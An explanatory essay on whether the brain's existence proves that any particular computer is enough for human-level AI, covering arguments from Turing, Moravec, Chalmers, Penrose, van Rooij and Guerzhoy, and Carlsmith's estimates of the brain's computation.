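# Whether the existence of human-level intelligence shows what hardware is enough for it

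## Stating the argument precisely

Human-level intelligence is the ability to do the range of cognitive tasks that people can do, about as well as people do. Human brains have this ability. A brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and contains around 100 billion neurons, which exchange electrical and chemical signals. An artificial system with the same ability would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), although definitions of AGI differ on which tasks the system must do and how well.

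Many people treat the brain as an existence proof for AGI, because it is an instance of general intelligence and so shows that such intelligence is possible. Some infer from this that it must be possible to build machines with enough computing power, or even that data centres already contain such machines and only the right program is missing. Others infer from the limits of computer chips that no such machine will be built.

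Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, much of it about the physical limits of chips. In a reader discussion from the winter of 2025–26, which the site frontpage reproduces, one anonymous commenter replied that the human brain had already shown general intelligence to be possible, so physical limits could hardly count against it. Another predicted that hobbyists would one day try to run human-level systems on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. The brain is decent evidence for the first claim but almost none for the second. Explaining why requires some definitions.

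### Hardware, programs, running and training

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a digital computer as having three parts. A store holds information, an executive unit carries out single operations such as a multiplication, and a control makes the machine follow its instructions in the right order. One of his examples of an instruction is the ten-digit number 6809430217. It means "add the number in position 6809 of the store to the number in position 4302, and put the result back in position 4302". The final 17 specifies the operation. Such instructions are kept in the store with the data, so a user who wants the machine to do a different job changes the list of instructions (the program) and leaves the machine itself (the hardware) unchanged.

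Turing concluded from this design that digital computers are universal. With enough storage and the right program, a digital computer can mimic any machine that moves in jumps from one distinct state to another. One computer can therefore do the work of all the others, "considerations of speed apart", and most disputes about hardware are about speed.

Engineers now produce most AI programs by machine learning instead of writing out the instructions. They start with a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure changes little by little, over many examples, until the outputs are good enough. The trained model still counts as a program. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses "software" to include trained models, and so does everything below.

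The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two decimal numbers, and a machine's speed in FLOP/s is the number of such operations it can do per second. Running compute is the computation a finished system needs to work, and training compute is the total used to produce it. The two can differ so much that a machine that runs a program easily may be far too slow to produce it. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image, by Carlsmith's figures, while its training took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times more.

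FLOP/s is also only one measure of a machine. The data have to fit in memory and reach the arithmetic units in time. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data per second that can move between a chip's memory and those units, and when it is too low, the units sit idle. Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum FLOP/s that a real workload achieves. Carlsmith's estimates assume that memory and bandwidth are adequate, so he warns that they don't show which actual computers would be sufficient.

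Hardware is sufficient for a stated level of performance if some program would reach that level on it, even if nobody has the program or any idea how to get it. The level has to be stated because a machine may be sufficient for one task and not for another. When the hardware for an ability exists before the program that would use it, people call this a hardware overhang.

Nobody can measure the running compute of a program that nobody has written, so researchers start from the brain, a working system with the ability in question. They estimate how much computation it does, or how much a computer would need to match it, and compare the figure with real machines. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the processing power and memory needed to match the brain's general performance. He extended past trends in computing to predict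 that cheap machines would have that much in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of the same type. Carlsmith is more careful. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, but each time he adds the condition that one has the right software, which may be very hard to create.

### Four claims that people run together

An appeal to the brain may be meant to support any of these:

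1. Physics permits human-level intelligence in a small, low-power object.
2. A digital computer could have human-level intelligence.
3. Computers that exist now could run it, given the right program.
4. People can find that program with the resources they have.

Claim 1 rests on the observation that people think and the premise that the brain works through physical processes alone. Given that premise, the claim is about as secure as a claim can be. However, it concerns an object that grew, and it leaves open whether anyone could build one.

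Getting from claim 1 to claim 2 requires the further premise that a digital computer can reproduce whatever in the brain affects performance, or can reach the same performance in another way. Universality alone does not establish this, because it covers machines with discrete states, and Turing did not think the mind was such a machine, even if it was wholly mechanical. The words "small" and "low-power" in claim 1 describe the brain, not the computer, so claim 2 would be true even if the computer were the size of a town and drew the output of several power stations.

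Claim 3 reintroduces size by adding the premise that at least one program that would do the job fits within the FLOP/s, memory and memory bandwidth of some existing machine. Turing recognized how much this leaves unspecified. The final form of his question was whether a particular computer, given adequate storage, a suitable increase in speed and an appropriate program, could play his imitation game, a test in which the machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation. The brain does not show how much storage, how much speed or what program a different kind of machine would need.

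Claim 4 adds the premise that people can find the program with the researchers, data, money and training compute they have. It therefore needs much more support than claim 1, though it is easy to go straight from one to the other. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) wrote that anyone who finds a naturally evolved thing can be confident that designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. He reasoned that evolution and technology both work by trying many possibilities, keeping the best and combining them, under limits of time and material, so a device too hard for technology to build ought not to turn up in nature either. But this argument depends on the premise that human technology can search as effectively, in the time it has, as evolution did over what Moravec put at two billion years. He believed that cultural evolution is faster by orders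 of magnitude, but conceded that biological evolution had had "a massive head start". The speed may make up for the head start, but the existence of brains does not show that it does.

A person can consistently accept the claims up to any point without accepting the rest. For example, someone who accepts the first three but doubts the fourth believes in a hardware overhang that may last a long time.

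### A true sentence that proves nothing

A shorter version of the argument is that if human-level intelligence is achievable, the hardware must permit it. This is true by definition, because achieving human-level intelligence on a machine means running a program on that machine that achieves it. For the same reason, the statement gives no information about whether any particular machine is sufficient.

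The sentence is circular when used as a step in a proof. To conclude that the hardware is sufficient, one must first establish that the achievement is possible on that hardware, and this already includes the hardware being sufficient. Someone might know that the achievement is possible because they have watched a machine do it, but then the observation is the evidence, and the sentence about achievability adds nothing to it.

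The circle is hard to see because people usually say "achievable" without specifying a machine or a date. Together with the premise behind claim 2, the brain supports the claim that *there is* some possible machine H and some program P that together reach human level. People often want a conclusion about one particular machine, such as this year's chips or the computer on the desk, but that inference confuses "some hardware" with "this hardware". The forum exchange about Dettmers contains an example. The commenter who said that the brain had settled the matter went on to ask who could rule out biological computers. Another reader pointed out that the essay was about how today's computers handle memory, where a larger store close to the processor is also slower. Biological computers may well be possible, but they are a different H from the computers the essay discussed.

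The other slip is from "eventually" to "already". The fact that something can exist does not imply a date by which it will. Moravec avoided this slip in a 1978 essay. He was confident that people could build intelligent machines, but he estimated that the machines of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow.

Sceptics can make both mistakes in the opposite direction, by going from "chips of this design will not do it" to "no hardware will", or from "not yet" to "never". The brain is a good counterexample to those conclusions, at least as far as physics goes. The commenter therefore had a point against the words "will not" in Dettmers's title, if not against his reasoning about chips.

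### Birds and steam engines

The standard comparison is with flight. Moravec used it early, in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), where he wrote that birds, bats and insects had clearly demonstrated that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it.

An engineer in 1850 who owns a steam engine watches a gull. The gull proves that a body heavier than air can fly on power it carries with it, which is claim 1. The engineer then has to assume that an engine can replace muscle and a rigid wing can replace a flapping one. This assumption corresponds to claim 2, and it turned out to be right. But the gull doesn't show whether this particular engine delivers enough power for its weight. To find out, the engineer has to weigh the engine with its boiler, water and fuel, measure its power, and calculate how much power a wing of a given shape needs to keep that weight in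 the air. If the engine falls short, claim 1 is still true, and a lighter engine might work. Even if the engine is good enough, somebody has to find the shape of the wing and a way to steer.

Moravec also wrote that flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" without an adequate ratio of power to weight, and cited the steam-powered aircraft of the American experimenter Samuel Langley. With enough power, even a roof shingle will fly, so the stronger the engine, the less the engineer needs to know about wings. If computing is similar, the size of the machine bears on claim 4 as well as claim 3, since a program that wastes most of its computation is presumably easier to find than an efficient one.

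His other example of flight with too little power was a human-powered aircraft, which people were then trying to build. In August 1977 Paul MacCready's *Gossamer Condor* flew a figure-of-eight course with a cyclist pedalling in the cockpit. Human legs had not become stronger in the meantime, so they had been sufficient all along, and every earlier attempt had failed because of its airframe.

### Success counts for more than failure

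A success proves more about hardware than a failure does, as the *Gossamer Condor* illustrates. In the notation above, H is sufficient if at least one P reaches the stated level on it, so a single success proves that H is sufficient. If a program falls short, either the machine or the program may be at fault, and the failure alone does not show which. Proving that H is insufficient would require excluding every P, including those nobody has thought of.

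If a program succeeds on one machine, it can also succeed on a larger one that has at least as much of everything the program uses. Its success does not show whether a smaller machine would be enough. Estimates of the brain's computation have a similar asymmetry. Carlsmith remarks that it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that it is strictly required.

When a program fails to match human performance, the program is not always to blame, because the hardware may be inadequate. A failure on a pocket calculator, for example, demonstrates nothing about the program's designer. John McCarthy, who co-founded the field of AI, came close to blaming the program in every case. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) says that whenever people do better than computers at a task, or computers need a great deal of computation to match them, this demonstrates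 that the program's designer does not understand the mechanisms that the task requires. This may be a good guide for researchers, but it is too strong as a rule of evidence.

An argument can show that a machine is too small only if it rules out every program the machine could run. An argument from the senses comes closest. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec considers the view that hardware is sufficient and only concepts are missing. He finds it plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deal with megabytes of raw data per second, enough to overwhelm computers past and present. If a machine cannot take in the data as fast as they arrive, no program will make it see in real time everything that a person sees. Even this argument is not quite conclusive, since a clever program might ignore most of the picture. Moravec had allowed a factor of ten for this possibility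 in 1976, and a critic wanted a factor of more than sixteen.

### What Turing, McCarthy and Moravec thought about hardware

The founders of the field disagreed about claim 3 from early on, and they stated their views more cautiously than a summary like "they thought that computers were already good enough" would suggest.

Turing argued in 1950 that the problem was "mainly one of programming", with some engineering still to do. He would have been surprised if satisfactory play in the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. That was about six thousand times the capacity of the computer then working at Manchester, which held about 165,000 digits. He considered a store of 10⁷ digits practicable with the techniques of the day. He saw no problem with speed, because the parts of a computer that correspond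 to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He took this as a margin of safety against losses elsewhere.

Turing did not claim that the computers of 1950 were sufficient. In his 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can digital computers think?*, he said that the computers of the time might be fast enough to imitate the brain but probably lacked the storage, and that a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer was probably necessary. His target was also well below human-level intelligence as defined above. He predicted that in about fifty years a program would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. An estimate of the storage needed for that does not apply to everything people can do.

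He also estimated the work claim 4 would require. He calculated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish the job in fifty years of steady work if none of it had to be discarded. (This comes to about 10⁹ digits, the same as his storage estimate.) He thought a faster method was desirable, and proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. This resembles the modern division between a learning procedure and a training run.

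Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) took a similar position in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the document that gave the field its name. They wrote that the speed and memory of computers of the time "may be insufficient" to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, which leaves claim 3 open, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have".

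McCarthy later dropped the reservation. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* he writes that, in his opinion, computers from three decades earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". Counting back from 2007, those are machines of the late 1970s, or older ones if the sentence comes from an earlier version of the text. This is claim 3 without qualification, though it mentions only speed, not memory. He was agnostic on claim 4, since he reported that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary and concluded that no one could predict when human-level intelligence would arrive.

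Moravec, a former student of McCarthy's, disagreed with him. In 1976 he compared computers with nervous systems, found that computers fell short by a factor of a million, and blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress. He argued that researchers were pursuing clever shortcuts that might not exist, when the state of electronics would let them close the gap in a decade. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, still held that the growth of computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines, and estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, called his view contrary to the orthodoxy of the early 1970s. He recalled McCarthy's position that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs, humorously put at two Newtons and three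 Einsteins.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) replied to the essay that spring. It is unsigned, but the file was in a directory under McCarthy's initials and the opinions match his. The writer thought that the computers of the time, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence, and doubted that even a billion times the processing power would be enough with the ideas then available.

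The reply also proposes a test. If only speed is missing, a slow computer should be able to do the job slowly. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10, the standard research computer of the time, would need 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to fully process one picture of a million points. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so the brute-force solution to vision should be demonstrable at once. The reply calls the statement that such solutions were known for most AI problems "simply false".

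This is a good objection to the idea that the programs already existed and only needed more computing power. It is weaker against Moravec's other point, that researchers with faster machines would find the programs sooner, because a person who has to wait two days for each result will not make many attempts. The objection also works only where a longer running time can make up for a slower machine. A robot cannot take two days to recognize a chair, and running a program for longer does not help if the machine has too little memory.

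The comments concede to Moravec that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include the million-fold increase in processing power. This is compatible with thinking the computers of 1976 were sufficient, because people may need a more powerful computer to find a working program than to run it. Twenty years of AI programs that fell short of human ability could not settle the disagreement over how powerful a computer is needed to run such a program. Those failures would be expected whether the hardware was too weak or it was adequate and nobody knew what to run on it.

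## Checking that a computer can do what the brain does

Claim 2, that a digital computer could have human-level intelligence, is true if a computer can either reproduce everything in the brain that affects performance or match that performance in another way.

The argument that a computer can do what the brain does is based on physics. Physical processes follow laws, and a computer can use those laws to calculate how a system changes in small steps of time. The error shrinks as the steps get shorter and the numbers more precise. Engineers already simulate weather and car crashes this way. If the brain is also a physical system, a large enough computer could simulate it too. With a keyboard or a robot body attached, the computer would produce the words and movements that a brain produces.

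A computer may not need to copy the brain, because human-level intelligence is defined by performance. A program that does the same tasks as a person equally well has human-level intelligence, even if nothing in the program resembles a neuron. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), otherwise severe critics of attempts to build AGI, illustrate this with sorting. Many different procedures will put a list in order, and brains, computers or water pipes can carry them out. A program that ignores biology may also need far less computing power than a copy of a brain. But sorting is only one task, and nobody has identified such a program for everything people do, so the claim that a computer can do everything the brain does rests mainly on the possibility of copying the brain.

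### Chalmers's emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the copying argument in premises. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues as follows:

- The human brain is a machine.
- We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
- Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. "Defeaters" are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.

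Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be one. Someone who denies that the brain is a machine has to hold that something nonphysical affects what it does, in a way that nobody could emulate or build. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for this strong version but does not consider the matter entirely settled. If the strong version were true, claim 1 would also lose its support, because it assumed a purely physical brain.

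The argument depends mostly on the premise about emulation. Chalmers derives it from the claims that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and that a close enough simulation of these processes will emulate any machine. These claims support the conclusion that some possible computer could emulate a brain, but not that this will be possible "within centuries". A brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and simulations of molecules usually advance by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time. At only one operation per atom per step, simulating a brain in real time would require 10⁴¹ FLOP/s, which is 10²⁶ times the figure that Carlsmith considers probably sufficient. Even this estimate is much too low, since calculating the forces on one atom takes many operations and an exact quantum treatment requires vastly more.

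An emulation that is practical to run therefore has to leave out almost all the physical detail, and the computability of physics does not show which details are safe to omit. Chalmers also argues for the premise on the grounds that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. This is an ordinary forecast about science, and attempts to emulate worms and flies are the best test of it so far.

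Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the premise even in principle. They dispute the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. They hold that people and the processes behind intelligence are complex systems, and that no model we can make will capture how such systems behave. They add that people act in "non-ergodic" environments, roughly ones where even a very long record of the past is not enough to work out the statistics of the future.

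This is largely right about prediction. Small errors grow quickly in many complex systems, so an emulation of a particular woman's brain would soon do something she would not have done. But if a few molecules in her own brain had moved differently, she too might soon have done something else, without being any less intelligent. The emulation has to cope with the world about as well as a person does, which does not require forecasting what any particular person will do. People cope with non-ergodic environments without an accurate model of them. To block claim 2, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that coping requires something no program can have, which is different from showing that complex systems are unpredictable.

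Chalmers's remaining premise, that an emulation would be AI, is true more or less by definition. He measures intelligence by behaviour and dispositions to behave, arguing that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical system but denies that a computer could do what it does. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), develops an earlier one by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Penrose's argument still has supporters, and *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) lists it among the serious challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

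Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent system of rules for proving statements covers basic arithmetic, and a machine can apply the rules, then the system leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. For any such system F, one can construct a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so G is true. Penrose supposes that F captures everything a mathematician can establish about arithmetic. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, but F cannot prove G, which contradicts the supposition. Since F could be any such system, Penrose concludes that no program matches the mathematician's understanding.

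Chalmers replies that AI does not have to be a computer program. If the brain relies on nonalgorithmic quantum processes, as Penrose thinks, engineers might build artificial systems that use the same processes. This is enough for Chalmers, who concludes only that there will be AI. But his reply does not support claim 2, which is about digital computers, so Penrose's argument needs a direct answer.

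The usual answer is that the mathematician sees only that G is true *if F is consistent*, which F can also prove. To go beyond F, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. This is far from obvious if F is a complete description of how a mathematician thinks, because F would be enormously long, nobody has ever seen it, and mathematicians make mistakes. Turing considered a similar objection in 1950 and replied that people had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits.

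Another, more concrete answer uses an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. The machine stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length, and all it does is look up the reply. The table is finite, so it is computable. For 1,500 characters typed on a keyboard with 30 keys, there are 30¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²²¹⁶, possible sequences, while the observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the machine. But it shows that uncomputability cannot be what prevents a computer from matching people over any limited period. The obstacle would have to be the program's size or running time.

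Penrose might still be right about the physics. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he has suggested that the relevant quantum processes take place in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. No established physical theory contains a process of the kind he needs, and Gödel's theorem gives little reason to expect one. If someone found such a process operating in the brain, claim 1 would still hold, but claim 2 would be in doubt.

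### Searle, Seth and simulated storms

John Searle objects that a program could answer questions as well as a person does without understanding them. In his Chinese room thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that neither the man nor a computer following the same rules would understand Chinese. On his view, simulating a process does not reproduce it, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not produce rain.

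But the story assumes that the answers are good. Someone can accept all of Searle's conclusions about understanding and still accept that a computer could perform as well as a person, and claim 2 is about performance. The rainstorm is a poor comparison for the same reason. A simulated rainstorm produces no water, but mental arithmetic produces a number, and a simulated calculator produces the same number as a real one. Translations, diagnoses and chess moves are like numbers in that a simulation can produce the real thing.

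Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, makes a more biological version of the objection. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, with a metabolism and a body to regulate. He also argues that one cannot neatly separate what a brain does from what it is, the way one can separate a program from the computer that runs it. His thesis is about consciousness, however, which he distinguishes from intelligence.

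*Integrating levels of explanation*, a 2026 article on open problems in cognitive science, links the question of whether a system without neurons could have cognition to the question of whether consciousness comes from a particular physical substrate or from a type of information processing. This link matters for performance only if consciousness helps produce behaviour in a way that no unconscious process could. Chalmers sees little reason to think that a computer could not emulate the role of consciousness, even if consciousness does help cause what people do. Evidence against him would have to be a task that people can do only because they are conscious.

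### Hinton's mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, raised a different difficulty in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware. Manufacturers take great care to make all chips of one type behave identically, so the same trained model can run on any of them and is not lost when one breaks. This takes energy and very precise manufacturing.

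Hinton suggested that it might be worth giving up the ability to copy what one computer has learned to another. Cheap analogue chips, no two quite alike, could each learn to exploit their own peculiarities. The connection strengths learned by one chip would then be useless on another, and its knowledge would be lost when the chip stopped working, which is why Hinton called this "mortal computation". Brains seem to work this way. Even if someone could measure the strength of every synapse in one brain, those values would be useless in another.

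So a list of connection strengths may not describe a brain adequately, and an emulation built from one could fail. This does not show that a computer can't have the same ability. A digital computer could simulate the brain's peculiarities too, with more computation, or it could learn the behaviour without simulating the mechanism. Hinton proposed moving knowledge between mortal systems by distillation, in which one system learns to imitate another's outputs without copying its connection strengths, much as a pupil learns from a teacher.

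Mortal computation, in which the program cannot be separated from the hardware, is a bigger problem for anyone who reasons from the brain's 20 watts to the power consumption of a digital machine. Hinton thought it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion connections on a few watts. If it is the reason the brain uses so little power, we should not expect a computer that separates program from hardware to use as little. But that separation allows a program to be copied exactly, and by 2023 Hinton had come to think that digital systems might be the better form of intelligence, because thousands of identical copies can pool what each learns.

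### The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues

The last objection comes from Van Rooij and colleagues, who accept for the sake of argument most of what the other objections deny. They grant that cognition is computation, that some algorithm behaves like a person, and even that this algorithm runs quickly, but they claim to prove that nobody can obtain it by learning from data. Strictly speaking, this is an objection to claim 4, about finding the program. But Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported the result to mean that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning, which sounds like a claim about hardware.

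They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, which consists of situations paired with what people do in them. The data have no errors and no bias, and she may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. Out of the set B of possible behaviours, some subset B_s is human-like in situation *s*. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A such that

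Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

and she has to succeed in finding one with probability at least δ(n). The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. Both ε and δ can be very small, as long as they are "non-negligible", which means that for large *n* they stay above 1/nᵈ for some fixed *d*. If two behaviours out of ten are human-like, for example, A has to be right slightly more than 20 per cent of the time.

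The theorem is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, which means that no method solves it in a time that grows only as a power of *n*. Faster machines help little with such problems. For example, if the time doubles with every additional digit, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more digits.

The proof links Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, we are given samples that each pair a string *x* with a single digit *y*. We are also promised that either a short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable.

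Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a human response. We would run it several times, test every program it produces on fresh samples and keep the best. If a perfect program exists, the method should find a program that does better than chance, and if no short program does better than chance, it cannot. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia's fast method does not exist.

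The proof also assumes that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. This assumption is unproved, but most computer scientists believe it, so it is not the proof's weak point.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that AGI is not inevitable, and that any system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out assembling a mind piece by piece, because a fast way of making the pieces and joining them would be a fast way of making the whole.

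### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out that the proof has a gap because D changes meaning. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, as long as there is a fast way to sample from it.

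The proof works only if Ingenia's method has to work on every distribution. If the method only has to work on human behaviour, it may fail on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there is no contradiction. But a theorem about every distribution is not specifically about people. It means that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program can produce, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

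Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human-like behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have learned to do it. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. These tasks are learnable because the data have structure and the learning method suits that structure. Human behaviour is also highly structured; for example, the moves in a record of human chess games must follow the rules of chess.

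Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealizations make Ingenia's job easier than the real one, so their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty. Guerzhoy answers that they also made the job harder by requiring success on arbitrary distributions, so the result is not a bound.

Guerzhoy doubts that the proof can be repaired by appealing to people's ability to follow algorithms. Some algorithms, such as those used in cryptography, produce outputs that no learner could work out from examples, so following them could be a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. But people need pen and paper for long calculations, and learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. The algorithms that people carry out are also probably close to known ones, and the data might contain the code for those. He leaves open whether a better proof exists, and he does not claim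 to have shown that human behaviour *is* learnable. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, published his reply in 2026.

The objection about D seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human-level intelligence. The forecast has a separate problem. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail even the theorem's low standard of doing slightly better than chance. But a random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, and language models give sensible replies far more often than that. The tests they cite, in which AI systems behave differently from people, are evidence that the systems fall short of a much higher standard. One could answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, but it does not specify how complex they must be before learning becomes infeasible, so it cannot support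 a forecast for the next few decades.

### Children learn, so what?

The theorem is about every possible distribution, so success on one of them cannot refute it. This answers another common reply, which is that the theorem must be false because children learn to behave like people in about twenty years. Children do this without having to learn an arbitrary distribution.

The theorem's conditions do not hold for children. Children start with a brain that already suits the patterns they will meet, and they can ask questions, try things out and get corrected. The languages they learn are also ones that earlier children managed to learn, since a language that children could not learn would not have lasted. The theorem guarantees that a learner of this kind fails on some distribution, but it gives no reason to think that human behaviour is that distribution.

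A defender of van Rooij and colleagues can reply that a child does not work out how to be human from data, because the child is already human and most of the program is in place at birth. This may well be true, but the difficulty then depends on the starting point, and Ingenia was free to use any method, including one with a good starting point. The theorem does not address whether engineers can find such a starting point.

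Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, applies the same reasoning to the whole Earth, so that it also covers the origin of the child's brain. The Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is an intractable problem, he argues, then either the standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong, which is the explanation he prefers, or something exponentially unlikely happened here and we notice it only because we are the result.

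Human intelligence could have evolved without unusual luck and without complexity theory being wrong. Complexity theory describes how the amount of computation needed grows as problems get larger, and the Earth is a single case of a fixed size. A problem can belong to an intractable family and still have one case that can be solved on a planet in four billion years. This would be little help to an engineer who had to repeat the same amount of computation.

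## Estimating the computation the brain's abilities need

Assessing claim 3, that existing computers could run a human-level program, requires an estimate of how much compute the program would need to run. Researchers base this estimate on the brain, but a brain has no FLOP/s rating, because neurons don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. So Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do every cognitive task that a brain can do. He assumes claim 2 is true.

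Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, which summarizes the long report, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one bridge across the river. If that bridge is brick, you can count its bricks, and if it is steel, you can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel. You may conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you won't learn the minimum, since a better design might need only 5,000. Carlsmith's figures likewise estimate an amount of computation that is enough, which may be far more than the minimum. They would be wrong if the calculation had overlooked something the brain's abilities depend on, but not if someone later matched those abilities with much less computation.

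### Adding up the signals

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its performance. A practical model has to leave out most of the physical detail. The neuroscientist Henry Markram estimates that a molecular simulation of the brain would need about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry.

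When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse called a spike runs down a long fibre, the axon, to junctions with other neurons called synapses. There it can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving neuron. If the voltage passes a threshold, that neuron fires in turn. The main sum counts the spikes that arrive at synapses each second and allows some number of operations for each:

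synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

- Low: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The number of synapses comes from multiplying about 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

Neurons fire less often on average than many earlier estimates assumed. They can fire more than 100 times a second, and several well-known calculations use about that rate, but a brain does not have enough energy to sustain it as an average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses. He estimated the average for the cortex at 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, though electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

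One FLOP per spike is enough for the simplest model, in which each synapse has a fixed strength and an arriving spike adds that strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for this addition, because the estimates he collects for the information in a synapse's strength run from a quarter of a bit to about five bits. The upper figure of 100 FLOP leaves room for complications. For example, a spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this.

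The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. This may take substantial computation, even though the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. A simulation may update every neuron a thousand times a second or more, whereas the estimate above counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less. The amount of computation then depends on the model of the neuron. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model uses differential equations for the currents through the cell's membrane. Eugene Izhikevich devised a much simpler model, which he reports can reproduce the same firing patterns with about a hundredth of the computation. The units in artificial neural networks are simpler still.

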